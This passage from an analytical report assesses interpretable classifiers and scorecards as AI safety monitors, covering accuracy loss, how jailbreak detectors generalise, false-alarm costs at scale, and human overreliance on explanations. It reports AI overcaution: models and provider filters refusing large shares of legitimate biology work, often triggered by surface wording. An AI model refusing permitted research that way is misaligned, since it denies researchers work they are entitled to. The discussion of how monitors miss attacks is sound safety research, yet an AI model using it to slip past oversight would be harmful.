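| Emotions in a comment | 28 | macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 |
| Missing verb in a sentence | the whole vocabulary | right word in the top five | 0.810 | 0.757 |

On toxicity, the AUC fell only from 0.973 to 0.971. The losses on emotions and missing verbs were much larger, at 6.4 and 5.3 points. The loss seems to grow with broader tasks. Telling sport from business takes only a few distinctions, which a small set of concepts can capture. Each extra possible answer requires more distinctions, and eventually a small set can't capture them all.

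The table alone doesn't prove this, since the rows use different measures and different language models. The amount of training data is another possible cause. Ranjbar and colleagues had 1.4 million comments for toxicity but only 43,410 for emotions, and the concept system's F1 was 0.124 lower on average for the eight rarest emotions, compared with 0.029 lower for the two most common.

Splitting the missing verbs into auxiliaries and other verbs gives better evidence, because the model and its training are the same for both groups. English has few auxiliary verbs, such as "have" and "been". On these, the concept system ranked the right word first 65.6% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model's 64.3%. On other verbs, it did so 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the ordinary model. For example, when the missing word in "we do not want to ___ hateful" was "sound", the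 concept system suggested "be", which fits the grammar but is the wrong word.

A safety monitor's place on this scale depends on how much its verdict covers. A refusal classifier may have only two answers, but "harmful" includes fraud, weapons, self-harm and much else. Even in the toxicity test, the loss in F1 doubled from 0.8 points on the main label to 1.6 points on the average of six labels, which included threats and insults. A monitor for one narrow kind of misuse could probably use named concepts while losing little accuracy. I expect a general monitor to lose more, but nobody has measured this by adding kinds of harm one at a time.

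Ranjbar and colleagues also tested what causes the loss. They trained the same small networks without the pressure towards distinct, seldom-active concepts, and macro-F1 on emotions was 0.451, about the same as the 0.459 with it. The loss therefore came from forcing the verdict through a small set of variables, not from making those variables distinct and seldom active.

Another version recovered most of the loss, raising macro-F1 to 0.509, against 0.523 for the unconstrained model. The researchers trained the language model on emotions, froze it, and only then added the concepts. But the model had already learned to sort emotions by then, and the concepts drew mainly on its last layers. They may therefore restate a classification the model has already made, much as PL-Guard's statement "the user request is harmful" does.

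The concepts do at least affect the verdict, unlike many explanations added afterwards. Setting the most supportive concepts to zero lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.35 on average for toxic comments, while removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it by 0.003. Developers can also adjust the concept values. A small learned correction to them roughly halved how much a comment's score moved when the researchers swapped one identity group for another, but it lowered F1 by a further point.

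### Counting words

Words are the inputs with the clearest names. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect jailbreaks from the frequencies of words, word pairs or short strings of characters, giving more weight to those that are rare across the training data. They added eight simple measurements, such as the prompt's length and its share of capital letters. For comparison, they trained two neural language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeBERTa-v3, on the same data.

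When the training and test prompts came from the same nine sources, the best word-based classifier, a set of boosted trees, reached an F1 of 0.968, compared with 0.974 for Gemma. But this test was probably easy for word-based classifiers. Majhi and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but many jailbreaks reuse one template with a new request inserted, so the test set likely contains near-copies of training prompts.

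They then trained on four sources and tested on the other five. The test set contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would score an F1 of 0.985, so recall is more informative than F1.

| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, unfamiliar sources | Recall, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on word counts | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26.0% |
| Linear classifier on word counts | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27.0% |
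| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 66.5% |

Part of the gap in recall comes from where the thresholds were set. The reported figures imply that Gemma flagged about 21 of the 100 harmless prompts and the boosted trees about three. A lower threshold would have let the trees catch more attacks, but probably not many more, because they classified 2,307 attacks as harmless with high confidence. That is 72% of all the attacks and nearly all of the ones they missed.

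Majhi and colleagues explain that a word missing from the training data gets almost no weight, so a prompt full of unfamiliar words looks much like a harmless one. This undermines the remedy of sending uncertain cases to a better model. When the researchers tried it with a small neural model, the word-based stage passed on only 20% of the unfamiliar prompts. The neural model recovered 397 attacks and raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, but it scored 0.981 when it read every prompt. The 0.981 may be inflated, because the neural model had a larger and more varied training set, which may have included the sources of the unfamiliar prompts.

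Word counts worked surprisingly well on prompts with random misspellings and invisible characters, where the boosted trees scored 0.948 and Gemma 0.687. Surface features therefore cope with damaged versions of familiar attacks, but they fail on attacks written in different words.

### Can the names be trusted?

A word count measures what its name suggests, but the names given to learned features are guesses, and Kantamneni and colleagues found several bad ones. One feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, described as mathematical or programming notation, separated short passages from long ones perfectly. It also identified news categories with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because the categories differed in length. A reviewer who saw "mathematical notation" among a news classifier's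 inputs would question the relevance of notation and miss the classifier's apparent reliance on length.

Ranjbar and colleagues checked their names more systematically, using three automated audits to compare the names of 100 concepts from the toxicity system with the texts that activated them. At least two of the three audits fully accepted 62 of the names. One rejected name referred to negative moral character, although several of the texts expressed thanks. Another referred to anti-Muslim sentiment, although the concept mostly responded to crude sexual language. Since concept values can be negative, a name may also describe the wrong end of the scale. About 22 concepts are active on a typical comment, so if they resemble the audited sample, around eight have names that the evidence doesn't fully support. The audits used language models and agreed only moderately on toxicity, so the true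 share of such names could be higher or lower.

An accurate name can still leave out a feature's limits. The name "living rooms", for example, doesn't show that the feature works only in English. Names are also a poor guide to which inputs to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight features for the living-room task by how relevant their descriptions sounded. Dropping the features with less relevant names raised AUC on changed data in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. But the feature ranked last for living rooms, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences. Either its name was wrong or the test set had a hidden quirk.

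The list of features depends on the autoencoder too. A larger autoencoder may split a broad feature such as "threats" into separate features for legal threats and threats of violence. In a related fault called absorption, a broad feature stops responding to cases that a narrower one covers. The "threats" feature might then not activate on a threat of arrest, and a reviewer who trusted the name would conclude that the message contained no threat. Kantamneni and colleagues found that varying an autoencoder's size from about 16,000 features to a million made little difference to how well probes worked. Developers therefore have little reason to prefer one size for its accuracy, even though reviewers would see a different list of features with each.

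Two training runs of the same autoencoder can also produce different features, because each run starts from random numbers. Heindrich and colleagues compared the directions in activation space that different probes use, though they didn't retrain their autoencoders. Ordinary probes fitted with different random seeds had very similar directions. The best autoencoder features for the same task bore very little resemblance to one another and only a slight resemblance to the ordinary probes. So the opaque probe was the more reproducible description of what the model had learned about the task, and each named feature was a partial substitute for it.

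### How many inputs are there really?

"Sparse" covers a wide range of sizes in this research.

| System | Inputs to the final calculation |
|---|---|
| Feature probe | 16 or 128 |
| Concepts for toxicity | 880, about 22 of them active per comment |
| Concepts for missing verbs | 768, about 546 of them active per sentence |
| Word-based classifiers | about 5,000 to 20,000 |

A person could do the final sum for a 16-feature probe in a few minutes with a calculator, but computing the 16 values would take much longer. Each feature is a weighted sum of all 3,584 activations that Gemma-2-9B produces at a token, so 16 features take about 57,000 multiplications. The ordinary, opaque probe takes 3,584, one sixteenth as many. Both probes also depend on a language model that nobody can run by hand.

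The toxicity system is harder to work through, because the reviewer also has to work out how much weight each layer gets. The reviewer can't work through even the last step of the missing-verb system. Neither system is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

The linear word-based classifier comes closest to being checkable by hand, despite having the most inputs. A 30-word prompt contains at most 59 single words and neighbouring pairs, so a patient person with the table of weights could retrace one verdict from raw text to score. But they couldn't remember all 15,000 weights or predict how the classifier would treat the next prompt. The classifier also missed 73% of the unfamiliar attacks.

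None of these experiments tested a real scorecard, with whole-number points and about seven conditions. The DeepMind results suggest that such a card might do fairly well on familiar prompts, since five features closed most of the gap there. But the card would still rely on the autoencoder to determine which conditions are met, so it would have the same losses on unfamiliar prompts that the probe had even when it could use every feature.

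## What does a small accuracy loss cost at deployment scale?

Losing one or two hundredths of AUC, as in the previous section, can add hundreds of thousands of false alarms a day when a monitor scans millions of harmless messages to find a few harmful ones. A checkable rule that looks nearly as accurate as an opaque classifier may therefore be useless for blocking requests by itself. It could still work for parts of monitoring that tolerate far more false alarms.

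### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90%. The monitor catches 900 of the harmful exchanges. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | False alarms per harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 8% | 11 |
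| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 8.8% | about 880,000 | 0.1% | 978 |

Even in the top row, eleven flags out of twelve are wrong.

The bottom row uses the rate at which GAVEL flagged a sample of ordinary conversations. The opaque classifier in the same test flagged 3%, or about 300,000 false alarms a day. GAVEL would raise 580,000 more than that, but neither system could sensibly block requests on its own at those settings.

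### Why AUC hides the problem

Two monitors with the same AUC can differ greatly in how useful they are to an operator, because AUC includes performance at thresholds that no operator would use.

Suppose monitor A ranks 90% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one and ranks the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Monitor B ranks every harmful exchange above 95% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 5%, which also gives an AUC of 0.95. With 1,000 harmful and 10 million harmless exchanges a day, monitor A can catch 900 harmful exchanges without a false alarm, while monitor B has to flag 500,000 harmless exchanges before it catches any harmful ones.

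We can roughly estimate the effect of a given loss of AUC by assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | False alarms a day at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 58% | 223,000 |
| 0.98 | 43% | 523,000 |
| 0.97 | 33% | 841,000 |

A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers recall by 15 points if the operator holds false alarms fixed, or adds 300,000 false alarms a day if the operator holds recall fixed. Real scores rarely follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, so a developer has to measure recall at the false positive rate it intends to use.

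A monitor has to process about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm before its developer can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Several of the tests described earlier had only 100 harmless cases, too few to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 2%.

### The refusal rates developers aim for

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of these classifiers after setting each one's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Nearly all of WildChat is harmless for this purpose, so the refusal rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. Fixing this rate makes the versions comparable at a setting that a company might really use.

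| System | Computing cost, relative to the old system | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: separate classifiers for requests and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the response together with the request | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for what it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

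The figure for the last system comes from running its classifiers in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. At 10 million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals a day. The trial doesn't measure recall, since nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Their own version of the old system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that improvement came before the changes in the table. Those changes reduced compute far more than they reduced refusals. The last system refused slightly more traffic than the one before it but used about an eighth of the compute.

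### Two thresholds

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. It treats a case as harmless if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is at or above an upper one. The prompted language model decides everything in between.

These are the error rates of the separate parts on short prompts. The weighted error also covers long prompts, conversations and jailbreaks.

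| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Best-supported new probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The simple probe's weighted error is high partly because it fails on very long inputs.

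When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare. In the example above, this weighting still treats one missed attack as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms, since one percentage point of false positives is 100,000 exchanges and one point of misses is ten attacks.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, so the improvement over Flash is uncertain. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error, presumably because the probe was already right about most of the extra ones.

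The cascade is also much cheaper, since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Kramár and colleagues report beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That result probably comes from a different setting from the one that sends 8% of prompts to Flash, which should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for every prompt. A fiftieth would correspond to sending around 2%.

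A cascade can be hard to check even when its arithmetic is readable. *Beyond Linear Probes* describes a cascade that starts with a linear probe and adds terms for combinations of activations only while the verdict is uncertain. It often matches the full model while using only slightly more parameters than the probe. Anyone can calculate exactly how much each pair of activations contributed to a verdict. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, two of the largest contributions were 0.005 each, out of a total score of 18.11. According to the paper, people can't easily make sense of such combinations.

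### A checkable first stage

Many false alarms are tolerable in a first stage that only decides what to escalate. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the small classifier in the earlier cascade escalated about 10%. GAVEL's 8.8% falls between them. So a rule that would wrongly block 880,000 exchanges a day could be acceptable if it only sent them to a better classifier.

The first stage would have to be cheap because it reads every exchange. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second, yet it accounted for 77% of the bill. A scorecard that a language model fills in would also be expensive to run on every exchange, but GAVEL's small detector and word lists wouldn't be.

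More seriously, later stages cannot recover harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. GAVEL's recall on other groups' phishing data was 76%. If it did equally well on all harmful traffic, 240 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges would never reach the second stage. At the 27% recall it achieved on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the linear word-based classifier would miss 730.

Biology shows why wording is a poor basis for this decision. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) tests AI agents on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. A word list would flag a routine task that asks for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, even though antivenom research involves similar work. It would pass a hazardous task that asks how to produce the protein in an attached file, because only someone who analyses the file will discover that the protein is toxic.

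The deployed systems often made the same mistake. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused more of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. The providers' filters made most of these refusals before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

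Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to surface wording, partly because systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones. That correlation could mean that some providers are stricter about everything, so the gap between the two kinds of task is better evidence. Asking the models to judge each task's risk helped only a little. GPT-5.5 and Grok then recognised 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%, and in one setup GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose to 20%.

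With a readable first stage, a reviewer could see why the system escalated a message, but an opaque classifier would still decide whether to refuse it. A refused user would learn only why their message was escalated.

### A checkable second stage

Putting the rule second reverses this. An opaque probe flags suspicious exchanges, and a checklist determines which of them to refuse. People can then read the basis for every refusal, provided the probe can't refuse anything by itself. To meet that condition, Gemini's cascade would need to drop its upper threshold, and Anthropic's would need to stop blending the two stages, since the probe supplies 55% of the weight in the final score.

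The second stage can also be slow. SafetyAnalyst takes 6.12 seconds per prompt, so screening all 10 million exchanges would take about 700 copies running around the clock, compared with 39 copies to screen 5.5% of them.

The checklist's accuracy is a harder problem. To keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1%, the checklist can wrongly refuse at most 10,000 of the roughly 550,000 harmless exchanges it receives a day, or 1.8%. PL-Guard's 16-statement checklist refused 14% of safe prompts. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 79,000 exchanges a day. The true number could be higher, because the probe has already flagged these exchanges as suspicious.

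Under this arrangement, any harmful exchanges that the probe misses go unchecked. It passes more than nine million exchanges a day without producing a reason that anyone can read.

### A checkable appeal

A developer could also keep its opaque monitor and use the checkable rule only when someone appeals a refusal. Suppose the monitor blocks 900 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones, and users appeal all 900 of the harmful ones but only 1,000 of the harmless ones. The developer would then apply the rule to 1,900 cases, nearly half of them harmful.

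The rule's false positive rate matters much less on appeals than on the full traffic, where the same error rates gave a precision of 0.1%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 8.8%, the rule upholds 810 refusals of harmful requests and 88 of harmless ones, so about 90% of the refusals it upholds are right. It would also release 90 harmful requests, lowering the system's overall recall from 90% to 81%. In practice the rule would do worse, since the appealed requests either fooled one classifier already or resemble those that did.

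People can handle this many cases. At five minutes each, reviewing 1,900 appeals a day takes about 20 eight-hour shifts, and checking all 10,900 refusals would take about 114.

The appeal rule would make a fresh decision, so it wouldn't have to imitate the opaque classifier or explain it. But an appeal can correct only the refusals that people contest. In this example, 9,000 wrongly refused users never appeal, and no one appeals when the system answers a harmful request.

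Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives some biology professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards. A developer could write the conditions for joining such a programme as a short checklist, which might be easier than writing one to assess the science.

### Refusing legitimate biology

A model with a low average refusal rate can still have a very high one in a particular field. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ in little except the protein. The benign version of one task asks for a molecule that binds to EGFR, a human protein, while the riskiest version asks for one that binds to a bacterial toxin.

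They sent the prompts to 19 models, which refused 20.0% of the benign requests on average. These are some of the individual results.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Riskiest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Opus 4.6 already refused all of the riskiest prompts, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them, but its refusals of benign work more than doubled. Refusing all of the riskiest prompts isn't necessarily correct either, because they still describe plausible research.

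A monitor can refuse most benign requests in one field while refusing very few requests overall. If 5,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges were benign protein-design requests and a monitor refused 76.6% of them, those 3,830 refusals would be only 0.04% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their tests, where the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers. A developer who wants to know how a checkable rule affects legitimate users has to measure false positives separately for the fields closest to the harm.

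The refused researchers also learned very little about why. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals cited safety policy, which they interpret as a sign that the refusals followed standard templates. With a scorecard, a biologist could at least see which condition their request had met.

### What a wrongful refusal costs

A mistaken refusal is sometimes only a nuisance, because a weaker model answers instead. But in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

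Refusals do more damage when an AI agent works through many steps, because one refusal can end the whole task. If each step has a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, a 20-step task fails about 18% of the time.

A refusal can also send a legitimate user to a less guarded model without keeping the information from anyone. A researcher's post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), describes a question about removing human cells from patient samples before looking for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, but all the other models in the comparison answered, including four with downloadable weights. A molecular biologist gave the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The comparison used only one question and one grader.

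That possibility matters when weighing refusals against missed harm. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

H × u > N × C

where H is the harm from answering one harmful request, u is the share of that harm the refusal really prevents, N is the number of wrongful refusals per harmful request caught, and C is the cost of one wrongful refusal. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, N is 11. If the requester could get the same help elsewhere nine times out of ten, u is 0.1, and H has to be more than 110 times C.

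H could be enormous for biological weapons, which is the reason Anthropic gave for accepting so many false positives when it launched Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The same post illustrates the difficulty with u. After outside researchers got past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Yet several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

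A monitor that better separates high-risk requests from ordinary ones can reduce both errors at once. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, found that models can refuse more high-risk biology questions without refusing more ordinary ones, and Grok's results above suggest the same. A less accurate checkable rule forces its operator to accept more of at least one error. At GAVEL's 8.8%, N is 978, which might be tolerable for a narrow monitor guarding against mass-casualty weapons but would be absurd for one that looks for spam.

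## Do people check simple scores, catch their errors and use them?

People who can see how a simple model works predict its output better, but in experiments, seeing how it works has seldom helped them notice when it is wrong. The case is stronger for having experts read a model once, before anyone relies on it, though they need to know the subject and take their time. Hospitals and lenders use simple scores widely, but that doesn't show that anyone rechecks the results.

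### Pricing apartments with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices. Most had help from a linear model, which works like a point score in dollars. One version of the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

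In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model, because it was more accurate alone than people who adjusted its predictions.

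To test whether people catch a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's price. This problem could be spotted from the model's weights, yet people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary US levels, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price.

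Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. Also, people who could work out the model's prediction had just written down a very high figure, which may have influenced their own estimate. People without the weights often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed too low a figure for its prediction, which helped them when they made their own estimate.

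The next two experiments support this account. When people priced every apartment before they saw the model, visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A warning is a simple remedy, but something has to detect the unusual cases. The researchers suggest training a second model to do it, and for a safety monitor that model would probably be opaque.

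The participants weren't property experts, and the flat fee gave them little reason to work hard. But more effort on the arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the model's error was leaving out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and a person can add up every term correctly without noticing that one is missing.

### When do explanations help?

More recent experiments mostly agree that seeing a model's reasoning can make people trust it too much. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared decisions made with an opaque model and with interpretable ones, controlling for people's prior beliefs. The interpretable models could lead to overreliance, and some did so more than others that seemed equally easy to understand.

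People can respond differently to the same rule when it is written in two ways. The scam card in the first section gives 2, 2, 2 and 1 points for its four conditions and flags a message at 5. The instruction "flag the message if at least three conditions hold" produces the same verdicts. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, tested a point score against an equivalent set of AND and OR conditions. People relied more on the point score, and their errors with it were more serious. When the score had fractional points, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the AND and OR version. This is a problem for scorecards, because whole-number points are supposed to make them easier to check.

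Explanations attached to an opaque model can have a similar effect. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

If those two figures held everywhere, explanations would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. For an AI that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about 3.4 points. But a safety reviewer mostly sees flagged messages, and in the earlier example of ten million exchanges a day, only 8% of flags were right even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With Khanna and colleagues' figures, explanations would then lower the reviewer's accuracy by about 3.9 points. Content reviewers may not respond like medical students, but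 anything that makes people agree with a monitor more often will lower their accuracy when most flags are false alarms.

In an experiment reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer people abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But people also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with following more wrong advice.

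In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI help, and explanations written in sentences led them to rely on the AI too much. Prompted language models that add a paragraph of reasons to each verdict may have the same effect.

Other results are neutral or positive. *Guided By AI* (2024) found that showing people more information about an AI's suggestions didn't change how often they used the suggestions or how much they overrelied on them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in patients' recordings. Transparent AI help made them more accurate and consistent, especially when they used it as a final quality check, but the work took them longer. The study measured accuracy against the standard used to train the AI, so agreeing with the AI was likely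 to raise the clinicians' scores.

The effort of checking may explain much of this disagreement. In the five studies of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Their overreliance depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. The paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make checking easy enough.

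This fits Senoner and colleagues' study, in which heat maps showed factory workers where to look for a defect. In a further experiment of theirs, non-experts took about as long per product image with heat maps (4.50 seconds) as without them (4.61 seconds). A scam card that highlighted "officers will come to arrest you" next to "threatens a penalty" might be just as quick to check, but SafetyAnalyst's list of roughly 415 effects wouldn't be.

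Reviewers who don't have time to check may add little. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) tested people with limited time on a language task. When the model was wrong, they were right at most 28% of the time, whatever help they had. Together with the model, they scored at least 9.5 F1 points lower than the model alone.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, less accurate than the networks, produced readable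 rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

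The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but not what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually intensive care, and a network might then treat pregnancy as protective. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same false pattern about asthma but which a person could fix by changing one number.

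On the dataset above, this choice lowered AUC by 0.09, several times the loss from most scorecards. But the figure may exaggerate what patients would have lost. The researchers tested the models on patients who had received the same kind of care as those in the training data, so treating asthma as protective improved a model's score. More test data from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because finding it required someone who knew about asthma to see the rule.

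Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable but more flexible model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up scores read from 46 graphs, one for each input, and ten heat maps for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

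The heart-rate graph also looked strange, because the model seemed to treat all rates from 40 to 120 the same. When the researchers looked into it, they found no recorded rates in that range, which they couldn't have learned from an AUC. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered normal rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician helped edit the same model. The team removed the effect of asthma and smoothed out a sudden rise in risk around age 86. They described the asthma edit as conservative, since the true risk for these patients may be higher than average. The records can't show how much higher, because these patients all got intensive treatment.

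*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that people often draw the wrong lesson from this case. The model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the hospital needed to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had stated that they assumed the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients. Changing the weight for asthma fixes one place where that assumption fails, but the rest of the model still predicts survival with hospital care. The paper still credits the readable model with revealing the problem.

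Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repairs before a doctor uses it to choose treatment. A person checking a model therefore has to know what it's for as well as what it contains.

A safety monitor could learn a similarly misleading pattern. Suppose a company fits a card to predict which accounts will cause harm, and its staff have always reviewed accounts that mention explosives. If those reviews prevented most of the harm from those accounts, the card might subtract points for mentioning explosives. A reader would probably notice the minus sign, but only if the card's conditions have accurate names.

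The pneumonia case is stronger evidence for building a readable model than for deploying one. The rule-based system exposed the asthma problem even though the project ended up using a different model. A developer could likewise fit a scorecard to a guard model's training data, look for absurd conditions, correct the data and then deploy the guard model. This wouldn't satisfy the project's researchers, who worried about what else the neural networks had learned, because a scorecard can expose only the patterns it can represent.

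### Checking one decision or auditing the rule

An auditor reads the whole rule once, and each correction applies to every later case. Auditing the pneumonia model's 56 graphs and heat maps at ten minutes each would take a little over nine hours. A person checking a single decision has much less time and sees only one combination of inputs, which may look normal even if the rule behind the decision is absurd.

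In the apartment experiments too, the visible weights helped the researchers, who studied the model as a whole, but not the participants, who used it on one apartment at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the apartments their model would misprice by reading its weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Zhu and colleagues' correction for patients in deep coma, described earlier, also came from reading the whole card.

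But giving experts a readable model doesn't guarantee a good audit. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts income. They were questions an auditor might ask, such as which age range had the best chance of a high income and why the model had misclassified someone. One group used an ordinary programming notebook, and the others had various tools for understanding the model.

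| Tools | Time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| Graphs of a readable model | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| Interactive dashboard for the readable model | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Graphs explaining an opaque model | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

People with graphs finished five times faster but made more mistakes. Many chose a wrong answer that looked obvious from the graph. The interactive tools, which Kaur and colleagues had hoped would make people think harder, took more mental effort to use than the plain graphs but did not improve accuracy.

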